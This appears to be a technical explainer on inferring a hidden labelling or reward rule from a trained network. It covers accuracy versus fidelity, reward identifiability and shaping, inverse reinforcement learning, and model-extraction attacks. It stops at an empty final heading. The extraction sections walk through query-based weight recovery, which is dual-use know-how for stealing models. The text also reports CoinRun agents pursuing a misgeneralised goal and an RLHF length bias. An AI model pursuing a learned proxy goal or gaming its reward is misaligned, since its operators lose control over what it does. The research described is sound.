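# Extracting a hidden labelling or reward rule from a trained neural network

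## The task: what is hidden, what is available, and what counts as an answer

Recovering a hidden rule from a trained neural network means inferring the criterion behind its training from the finished network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted on examples, so the people who run one often have no written statement of what it does. Researchers sometimes turn this problem into a contest. In one, Stephen Casper sorted a public collection of handwritten digit images into two classes by a criterion he kept secret, then trained a small network on them. Entrants got the network, the images without his labels and a few hints, according to the solvers' account in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*. The network matched the secret labels on 95.58% of test images, and entrants had to state the criterion.

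The same question applies to systems that learn from scores instead of labels, such as game-playing programs and chatbots. For these systems, the hidden information is which behavior earned high scores.

### Networks, labels and rewards

A network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of the last layer are the network's outputs. The textbook chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits* describes a network with 784 input values, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, a middle layer of 15 neurons, and an output neuron for each of the ten digits. It has 784 × 15 + 15 × 10 = 11,910 weights and 25 biases. The weights and biases stay fixed after training, while the activations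 change with each image. Many classifiers convert their output scores, called logits, into probabilities that sum to one.

MNIST, the standard digit collection, has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. To train a network on labels, the training program runs images through it, compares the outputs with the labels, and computes a loss, such as the average squared difference. It then works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats. This is called gradient descent. The calculation uses only the numerical labels, not the program that produced them, so two labelling programs that agree on every training image would produce exactly the same network from the same starting point.

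Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead of examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates it with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A policy maps states to actions, for example "heater on below 70". Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

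Nobody can write such a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this by learning the reward too. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally they tune the language model to score well on the reward model. A prompt now plays the part of the state and the whole response that of the action, usually with no discounting. The quantity to maximise is

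average reward − β × KL(tuned policy ‖ original policy)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the original's, and a larger β holds the two closer together. The behaviour that results is therefore a compromise between the reward and the starting model, which matters to anyone trying to infer the reward from it. There is also no short program to find here, because the training reward is itself a network. The most an examiner can hope to state is a regularity in it, such as a preference for longer answers. Lambert describes that length bias as a common symptom of badly applied RLHF.

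### Five things "the rule" can mean

An invented example shows why "find the rule" is ambiguous. A designer labels whole numbers 1 if they are prime and 0 if they are not, and trains a network on the numbers from 3 to 8, each written as four binary digits. Suppose training ends with a single neuron that has weight 2 on the last digit, weight 0 on the other three, and a bias of −1. It outputs 1 when its sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Odd numbers end in a binary 1, so their sum is 2 − 1 = 1, while even numbers end in 0, so their sum is −1. The neuron therefore fits all six labels by computing whether a number is odd.

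"The rule" could then be any of these:

- the **program** the designer wrote, "1 if the number is prime";
- the **labels** that program yields on given inputs, here 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 (for a system trained on rewards, the scores);
- the **function** the network computes, meaning its output on every possible input, here 1 for each odd number from 0 to 15;
- the **mechanism** by which it computes that function, here one weight on the last digit;
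- the **objective** that a trained agent's behaviour promotes, which has no counterpart in a network that only sorts numbers.

An examiner who answers "odd numbers" is right about the training labels and the function, but the program's rule is "prime numbers". That rule doesn't describe the network, which gives 1 for 1, 9 and 15 and gives 0 for 2. Another network could compute the same function by a different mechanism, with one neuron that fires for odd numbers below 8, a second that fires for odd numbers from 8 up, and a third that fires if either of them does. "It looks only at the last digit" would be false of that network.

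This concern has come up in practice. The second part of Casper's contest used a small transformer (the type of network behind language models). In their follow-up post, also titled *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, the solvers report that they understood how the network assigned its labels but never found the original labelling function, which they argue the network had not learned.

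The objective requires an agent, and the standard example comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, where the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end. Knowing that the agent was rewarded for coins is therefore a poor guide to what it does, even though it correctly describes the training reward. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough to produce agents that collected coins anywhere.

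Even "move right" was at first a guess, because an agent heading for the tall wall at the end of the level would look the same in ordinary play. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments before preferring "move right". They also attribute an objective to a policy only if it is goal-directed, which requires its behaviour to be more probable under a mixture of reward-seeking agents than under a mixture of arbitrary policies. They computed this comparison explicitly in a small gridworld. For larger systems, researchers usually attribute an objective on the looser judgement that the behaviour is competent and aimed at something.

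### Accuracy and fidelity

A proposed answer needs two scores because the network and the hidden rule can disagree. Accuracy is agreement with the labels the hidden rule assigns, and fidelity is agreement with the network's outputs. Both terms are adapted from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes a copy of a network that gets the task right from one that matches the original, mistakes included. On the sixteen four-digit inputs of the toy case, "odd" has 100% fidelity and 75% accuracy, while "prime" has 75% fidelity and 100% accuracy.

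In practice an examiner can usually measure only fidelity, since the true labels are hidden, and rules with the same fidelity can differ in accuracy. Suppose a two-class network is 95% accurate and a proposed rule matches it on 96% of the same inputs. The rule is 99% accurate if all its disagreements with the network fall on the network's mistakes, and 91% accurate if none do. The true rule would have a fidelity of only 95%, so the candidate with the highest fidelity is not necessarily the one the designer wrote.

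### What the examiner has to work with

The methods open to an examiner depend on what the owner of the network hands over.

| Access | What the examiner sees | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | A label for each chosen input | Fitting a surrogate (a simpler model such as a decision tree or a formula); searching for inputs where the label flips |
| Answers with probabilities | The label and how strongly the network favours it | The same with fewer queries, since a change in the input registers before the label flips; for some small networks, solving for the weights |
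| Sampled behaviour | An agent's moves or a language model's responses | Looking for patterns; inferring a reward that would explain them |
| The model before and after tuning | Both models' responses to the same prompts | Inferring the training reward from what tuning changed |
| Full weights | Every weight and activation, with the ability to alter them | Attribution (scoring how much each part contributed to an output); ablation (replacing part of the activity to see what changes); further training |

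Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call the top row black-box access, the bottom row white-box access, and partial access to the internals grey-box access. They count output probabilities as grey-box information, while Jagielski and colleagues treat them as an ordinary reply to a query. The difference matters in practice because the method Jagielski's group used to recover the weights of two-layer networks from queries alone needs double-precision numerical outputs and does not work with only labels.

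If the examiner can see only the network's answers, sixteen queries are enough to determine the whole function in the toy case. But there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 28-by-28 images with 256 grey levels per pixel, so the examiner has to choose which to query. Casper and colleagues point out that this choice biases the findings. With the full weights, the examiner knows exactly what is inside the network, but a list of 11,910 numbers is not a statement of a rule, just as the images were not.

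Casper's group also describe outside-the-box access, which means access to training data, source code and documentation. Most of this is normally withheld in a hidden-rule problem, since the labelling code would be the answer. Entrants in the digit contest did have the images, so they could run any candidate criterion on realistic inputs.

### Two neighbouring problems

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward from its behaviour, assuming that the agent is good at obtaining that reward. Roboticists use it to learn from demonstrations. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, apply IRL to language models by treating the text so far as the state and the next token, a word or piece of a word, as the action. They pair a non-toxic response from the RLHF-tuned model with a toxic one from the untuned model, then fit a reward that scores the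 tuned model's response higher.

Model extraction means querying a network and using its answers to build another network that reproduces them. The usual motives are theft, which saves the cost of training, and reconnaissance, in which an attacker studies the copy's internals to prepare an attack on the original. The strictest standard, which Jagielski and colleagues call functional equivalence, requires the copy to agree with the original on every input.

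IRL infers the reward behind behaviour, and model extraction produces a working copy. Rule recovery should produce a statement that a person can read, apply to a new case and check. A perfect copy of the toy network would answer all sixteen inputs correctly even if nobody had described its rule using the word "odd". An inferred reward can be just as hard to interpret. The one in Joselowitz's study is a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations, and it becomes a rule only once somebody works out what the heavily weighted ones respond to. Both techniques still help. Extraction gives an examiner with query access a copy whose internals they can inspect, and IRL narrows down what the behaviour promotes.

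### Why anyone wants the rule

Auditors want to know the hidden rule because a network can behave well on a test set while using a bad criterion. Casper and colleagues describe a system that passes simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. In some jurisdictions, including the European Union, people harmed by an automated decision may also have a right to an explanation. An auditor mostly needs the function and, for an agent, the learned objective, because those determine what happens to people. An engineer debugging a failure needs the mechanism, to know which part to change.

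Scientists are often interested in the labels themselves, because no one wrote the program that produced them. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines a 7-billion-parameter model of DNA data that, with a classifier on top, detects Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. The researchers had expected chemical marks on the DNA to matter most, but found that the internal features driving the classification tracked the length of DNA fragments. They then built a far simpler classifier from 11 fragment-length measurements. On a separate group of 25 people it scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.95. This is weak evidence about the disease, and Goodfire caution that fragment length may reflect real pathology or an artefact of how the samples were collected. Examining the model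 showed what drives its predictions, but laboratory work is needed to establish whether fragment length also separates patients from healthy people.

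## What the evidence can and cannot settle

A hidden rule is identifiable if the available evidence fits only that rule, or only rules that are equivalent for the purpose at hand. When two rules predict the same observations, more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires a different kind of evidence or an assumption.

### Labels and functions

In the number-sorting example, the designer labelled six of the sixteen four-bit numbers. The other ten could have any labels, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions agree with the training data, including "prime" and "odd". Querying the network on all sixteen numbers shows which of these functions it computes, but not which one the designer had in mind, because the designer's labels for the other ten numbers played no part in training. Any reason to favour "prime" as a guess at the designer's program has to come from outside the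 network, for instance from what people tend to write when they set a puzzle.

Many different programs can also compute the same function. "The last binary digit is 1" and "dividing by two leaves a remainder" give the same answer for every whole number, so no query can show which rule the network follows. Finding out requires examining the network's internals.

Internal evidence can also be ambiguous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes underspecification, where many models fit the same data, from overdetermination, where one system contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour on their own. It recommends addressing underspecification by restricting which explanations are considered, for example by limiting their complexity, and overdetermination by using more targeted interventions on the system.

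### Many mechanisms for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured the ambiguity by brute force. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They asked which of these the network uses, and where.

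Researchers searched in two directions for explanations of how a network computed XOR. Starting from the network, they listed the circuits (subnetworks) that still computed XOR with everything else removed, then every way of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidate constructions of XOR and looked for neurons that could stand for the intermediate gates. They tested each candidate with interchange interventions, which involve running the network on one input, overwriting the chosen neurons with their values from another input, and checking that the output changes as the algorithm's would after the same swap. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined 159 ways of matching them to the network.

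As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The number of circuits found is a poor measure of how many different computations are going on, because some circuits differ only trivially. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that if the definition of a circuit doesn't require it to be minimal, adding an idle variable or changing coordinates produces another faithful circuit. However, Méloux and colleagues excluded trivial variants such as swapping 0 and 1, and they report that preferring the sparsest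 circuit still didn't single out one explanation.

Evidence from language models supports that caution. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt, with tokens ranging from common to rare. The circuits differed between common and rare tokens, and even between repeated runs on tokens of the same frequency. Yet connections found with one set of tokens also helped with the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two different mechanisms. The extraction method apparently produced different circuits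 for the same computation.

Redundancy can also be real, with two separate sets of neurons each able to produce the same answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models questions with an intermediate step. For example, to reach the answer "Scar", a model first had to work out that the film's main character was Simba. Copying the activity of 12 selected neurons from a run on just the first step made the model favour the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer and 4 of the 13 where it had been surer, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

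Interventions also provide weaker evidence if the examiner has too much freedom in choosing how to map the network onto the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak conditions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They obtained a 100% score on interchange interventions from language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. Allowing only linear maps removes the problem, but the conclusion then depends on assuming that the network stores information linearly.

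Having many explanations for one network is a limited problem for rule recovery. All of the roughly 45,700 explanations of the XOR network give the same XOR table, so an examiner who only wants the function can ignore the choice between them, though an engineer who plans to edit one neuron can't.

### Why a zero reward explains any behaviour

With rewards, the ambiguity reaches the answer itself. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Take a reward R that depends only on the state, and suppose the agent always chooses action 1 (the actions can have different names in different states, so this loses nothing). Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving between states under action 1, and Pₐ the same table for another action a. The value V of each state is its reward plus the discounted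 value of what follows:

V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average, which means that for every action a and in every state

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Setting R = 0 reduces this inequality to 0 ≥ 0. If the reward is always zero, no action is better than any other, so every action is optimal. The same is true of any constant reward.

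Even after constant reward functions are excluded, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose an agent can choose between two rooms, A and B, and always chooses B. If the agent maximises reward, this implies only that R(B) ≥ R(A). Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B fit, and so do −500 and 3. Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms select a single answer by adding a criterion, such as favouring the reward that makes the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. The algorithm's designer chooses that criterion, and the agent's behaviour provides no evidence for it.

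### Potential-based shaping

Even rewards that look meaningful can differ in ways that never affect what an optimal agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified the most important family. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s' by action a to

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

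Suppose an agent chooses between two routes, each with one stop halfway, and γ = 1. The left route gives rewards of 0 and then 10, and the right route gives 4 and then 5. If the potential is 6 at the left midpoint, −1 at the right midpoint, and 0 at the start and the end, the left rewards become 0 + 6 − 0 = 6 and 10 + 0 − 6 = 4. The right rewards become 4 − 1 − 0 = 3 and 5 + 0 + 1 = 6.

| Route | Original payments | Shaped payments | Total under both |
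|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, then 10 | 6, then 4 | 10 |
| Right | 4, then 5 | 3, then 6 | 9 |

The agent goes left under both the original and the shaped reward functions. Under the original, it appears to give up an immediate reward for a larger one later, while under the shaped version it takes the larger reward first. An examiner can't determine which description is right by watching it go left.

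The totals survive because each midpoint's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The general proof, which Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out line by line, uses Q*(s,a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. This satisfies the Bellman equation, in which E denotes the average over possible next states:

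Q*(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') + γ maxₐ' Q*(s',a')]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the brackets:

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ' (Q*(s',a') − Φ(s'))]

The first three terms in the brackets are R', so this is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, and its solution is Q*(s,a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the best action stays the best. When γ = 1, the potential Φ must be 0 at the end state.

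A bonus that isn't a difference of potentials can change behaviour a great deal. In Klassen's example, a bicycle loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 at a goal. Suppose it also gets a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, with no penalty for going back. A step forward followed by a step back then earns 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle does best by repeating the pair forever. If the bonus instead comes from potentials that rise by 3 per step, the pair earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same total as without the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell show that potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive constant are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour without further assumptions about the environment. In any one known environment, other changes may preserve it too, which makes it even harder for an examiner to identify the original reward rule from behaviour.

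Watching an agent learn may not reveal its reward rule. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives the plain rewards but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. Under a broad class of policies, nobody could tell the two learners apart from their behaviour.

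### What narrows the class

An agent that sometimes takes the second-best action reveals more than one that always takes the best, because the frequency of its mistakes shows how close the two actions are in value. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that receive a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping their choices random. Such a maximum-entropy agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where Q(s,a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s, including future bonuses.

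With λ = 1, this agent takes the left route with probability e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁹), or about 73%. If all the payments were twice as large, the probability would be 88%. An examiner who knows λ can therefore infer the scale of the reward from how often the agent goes left. A zero reward no longer explains every behaviour, because it would make every action equally likely. But the shaped payments also produce 73%, since the totals are the same.

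Cao and colleagues prove that this is the general situation. For a fixed policy π, choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then makes π the maximum-entropy policy and v its value:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

With 100 states and four actions, the reward has 400 unknown numbers. The policy gives only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so 100 degrees of freedom remain. Setting v to zero gives f = λ log π, a reward that only restates the policy.

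A second agent with the same rewards and a different discount factor can distinguish the original payments from the shaped ones. At γ = 0.5, the original payments make the left route worth 0 + 5 = 5 and the right route 4 + 2.5 = 6.5, so the agent goes left only 18% of the time. The shaped payments, held fixed, make the left route worth 8 and the right route 6, so it goes left 88% of the time. The observations at both discount factors give two equations, which together show that the left route pays 4 less at first and 5 more later. Cao and colleagues show that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, can determine the whole reward up to an added constant, provided that no non-constant potentials in the two settings change the reward in the same way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise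 explains that observing both environments doesn't help if one can shape the reward differently in each and end up with identical results.

An examiner can learn still more by choosing the agent's environments. Amin and Singh (2016) give an algorithm for an examiner who can place the agent in any environment, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The number of environments the algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Few examiners have that much control, but the paper also gives a weaker procedure for those who don't.

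Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups together all the rewards that would produce the same data, even with unlimited observations. The data are sufficient for a task if every reward in a group gives the same result on that task. Rewards that differ only by shaping are therefore interchangeable for computing an optimal policy, but not for finding out what the agent gains at each step.

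Another of their transformations shows what can go wrong when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for the first state and 0 for the second average 5, as do rewards of 0 and 10, so the agent behaves the same under either. If the odds shift to 90:10, the averages become 9 and 1, and the agent's behaviour can differ. Behaviour doesn't constrain the rewards for transitions that can't happen, which will matter for CoinRun.

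The same limit applies when a reward depends on hidden labels. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) studies robots whose tasks have several stages. A reward machine tracks the stage, and a labelling function specifies which event each location represents. The examiner can see neither. If the robot behaves differently in the same location after two journeys, the machine must have been in different stages, and enough such pairs constrain both the stages and the labels. For an environment with 16 locations and at most three stages, journeys of 16 × 3² = 144 steps provide every constraint that longer ones could. Even then, the examiner can recover only a machine and labelling that would produce the same behaviour, and there may be several.

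### When the agent's competence is unknown

All of these results assume that the examiner knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) drops that assumption. Suppose an agent takes the right-hand route in the example above. It may value that route more, or it may value the left route more but be short-sighted and take the 4. If the examiner has to infer both the reward and the planner (the procedure that turns rewards into actions), any reward is compatible with the behaviour, given a suitable planner.

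The natural response is to prefer the simplest combination. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, because three absurd explanations are always available:

- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing whatever the policy does;
- a planner that always picks the worst action, with the negative of that reward;
- a planner that ignores rewards and just outputs the policy, with a reward of zero.

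Given the policy, each of these absurd explanations takes only a short recipe to write down. The true planner and reward also specify the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it. So the shortest description of the policy is at most slightly longer than the true explanation, and the absurd explanations are at most slightly longer than that description. They may well be shorter than the true explanation, which also has to specify which part is preference and which is error. Reversing the sign of both the true planner and the true reward adds a few symbols at most, but it turns everything the agent wants into something it wants to avoid.

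Small differences in length can matter, because a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit would make an explanation ten bits longer 1,024 times less probable. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the true explanation to be the shorter one, and for the sign reversal the difference in length is tiny. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the examiner needs assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and that these can't be learned from behaviour.

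Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested what such assumptions could achieve in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a network to imitate the agent's planner, using either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the agent is close to optimal. Learning the planner could beat assuming the wrong one. However, replacing an exact planner with a learned approximation reduced performance by more than learning the agent's biases improved it. Their approach is consistent with the impossibility result because it relies on extra information.

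Another reply is that the argument concerns behaviour alone, and an examiner with the weights can see more. Inspecting the weights would help rule out the planner that ignores rewards, since a lookup table and a search over future outcomes look different inside. It helps less with the sign of the reward, because a network that computes a number for each action and takes the highest can equally be described as computing the negative of that number and taking the lowest. Which of the two counts as the reward depends on the description chosen.

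A trained network's history is also evidence about its reward. If an examiner knows that the agent was trained by reinforcement learning, then they know that training made rewarded actions more likely, and they can discard the idea that the agent was systematically seeking low reward. I think this is the best reply available for artificial agents, but it constrains the reward only in situations that came up in training.

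### Coins and right-hand walls

In CoinRun, the coin never moved during training, so "10 points for the coin" and "10 points for reaching the end" gave the same reward on every run. Either rule would have produced exactly the same agent from the same start, just as two labelling programs that agree on every training image would produce the same network. Even full access to the finished network therefore could not reveal which rule the designers wrote.

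Experiments do help with the separate question of what the agent learned to pursue. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in some levels, which makes it possible to distinguish the two candidate objectives. The agents' behaviour in those levels counts against "reach the coin" as their learned objective.

These moved-coin levels do not count as the second environment in Cao and colleagues' theorem. The theorem requires the agent to be optimal for the same reward in both environments, and these agents had never trained with the coin elsewhere. An examiner who assumed they were optimal there would wrongly infer that the training reward was for going right. To learn about the training reward from the new levels, someone would have to continue training the agents there with the original scoring program and see whether they started going back for the coin.

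## Recovering a labelling rule by querying the network

A classifier is easier to study than the CoinRun agent in that the examiner can feed it any input and see the output, which is direct evidence about the function it computes. With enough outputs, the examiner can build a copy of the network (model extraction) or fit a surrogate that a person can read, such as a decision tree, a state machine or a formula. The copy usually matches the network more closely, but only the surrogate is a candidate for the rule.

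### Solving for the weights

The simplest network to copy is a logistic classifier, a single neuron that outputs the probability p of label 1. With two inputs, it computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and passes z through the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), reverse that step and give back z. Every query therefore yields one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. Suppose three queries go like this:

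| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.047 | −3 | w₂ + b = −3 |

The bias is −1 and the weights are 2 and −2. The classifier outputs label 1 when 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 is positive, which means x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 0.5. A fourth query, at (1, 1), tests the assumption that the network is a logistic classifier. The recovered weights and bias give a probability of 0.269 there, and any other output would refute the assumption.

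A classifier with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries determine it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this method to copy classifiers trained on a range of two-class data sets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies matched the originals on every input they tested. The size of the original training set did not affect the number of queries needed.

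A hidden layer makes the equations non-linear, so the same researchers trained a copy by gradient descent to reproduce the original's probabilities. For a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknowns, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2% of test data but only 94.3% of inputs drawn uniformly from the input space. With 11,125 queries, both figures passed 99.9%. A fidelity score depends on which inputs the examiner compares, and scores on different sets of inputs tend to differ most when there are few queries.

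If the network returns only labels, the three queries above yield 0, 1 and 0, and infinitely many straight lines fit those labels. The examiner can still find the boundary by bisection. The label changes somewhere between (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the examiner queries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten steps locate the change at x₁ = 0.5 to within 0.001. A second search, between (0, 1) and (2, 1), locates a change at x₁ = 1.5. The line through (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 1) is x₁ − x₂ = 0.5, the same rule as before, but finding it this way takes about twenty queries instead of three.

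Labels do not reveal the scale of the weights. A classifier with weights 20 and −20 and bias −10 would give the same labels with more extreme probabilities. Someone who only wants the labelling rule does not need the scale. Copying a larger model from labels alone takes more queries. Tramèr and colleagues' labels-only copies matched the original models on more than 99% of the input space, but needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation solving.

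### How kinks reveal the weights of a ReLU network

Many networks use the ReLU function, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of such neurons is piecewise linear, meaning its output changes at a constant rate until some neuron switches on or off and the slope changes. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, use these changes in slope to recover the weights.

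In an invented example of the calculation, the examiner does not know that one hidden neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1), that the output layer multiplies the result by 3, or that the rest of the network adds a slope of 1 in each direction nearby.

1. The examiner holds x₂ at 0 and increases x₁. The output rises by 1 per unit at first and by 7 per unit later. Bisection places the kink at (0.5, 0).
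2. The examiner measures the slopes in both directions just to the left of the kink, getting (1, 1), and just to the right, getting (7, −2).
3. Subtracting gives (6, −3). The other neurons cancel because none of them switched, so (6, −3) must be a multiple of this neuron's weights.
4. Taking the weights as 2 and −1, the bias must be −1, because the neuron's sum is zero at (0.5, 0).

The choice of multiple doesn't matter, since doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged. But the sign does, because a neuron with weights −2 and 1 and bias 1 has its kink in the same place but is active on the other side. To find the sign, the examiner changes the input so that only this neuron's sum changes. The output moves when the sum rises above zero and stays the same when it falls below. Once the first layer is known, the examiner can calculate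 its activations for any input and apply the same idea to the next layer.

Carlini and colleagues copied a digit-recognition network of about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 3 parts in 100 million on any input. The method requires knowing the architecture, querying arbitrary inputs and receiving unrounded outputs in 64-bit precision. Small errors grow with depth. An error of one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which could make recovery of the third fail, so the researchers had to refine each layer before recovering the next.

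### Extraction from labels alone, 2024 to 2026

An examiner who sees only labels cannot observe the slopes, but the boundary between two labels is made of flat pieces and bends wherever it crosses a neuron's kink. The examiner can find the boundary by bisection, follow it to a bend and compare its direction on either side. Several bends caused by the same neuron determine that neuron's weights up to sign.

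Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, gave the first method that can in theory recover a functionally equivalent network from output labels alone, but it takes exponential time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reduced this to time polynomial in the number of neurons and layers, assuming that the examiner can find inputs at which each neuron switches on or off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that some neurons in trained networks are active on practically every input, and that finding an input that switches one off becomes exponentially harder with depth. A neuron that stays active produces no bend of its own in the decision boundary, so their remedy infers its contribution from bends caused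 by the next layer. The resulting copy matches the original on inputs where the neuron is active.

In September 2026, the same three researchers combined the earlier steps into a complete attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). Using labels alone, they copied networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on digits or on pictures of clothing. They recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The attack took about 5 billion queries for each four-layer network and about 105 billion for each six-layer one.

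Agreement with the originals was between 98.5% and 100%, but the test inputs were random noise, not images. The researchers also used noise to decide which neurons were almost never active, and a neuron that is inactive on noise could respond to a handwritten 7. Agreement on digits may therefore be different.

Other work from 2026 relaxes the remaining restrictions. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) makes extraction several orders of magnitude faster by speeding up the identification of bends that belong to the same neuron. It also extends the approach to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch of an image. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks whose architecture the examiner doesn't know. Even so, an extraction that takes 5 billion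 queries for a network with 64 hidden neurons only shows what is possible in principle. An examiner who can run a network that many times usually has it on their own computer and can read the weights.

### Training a copy on the network's answers

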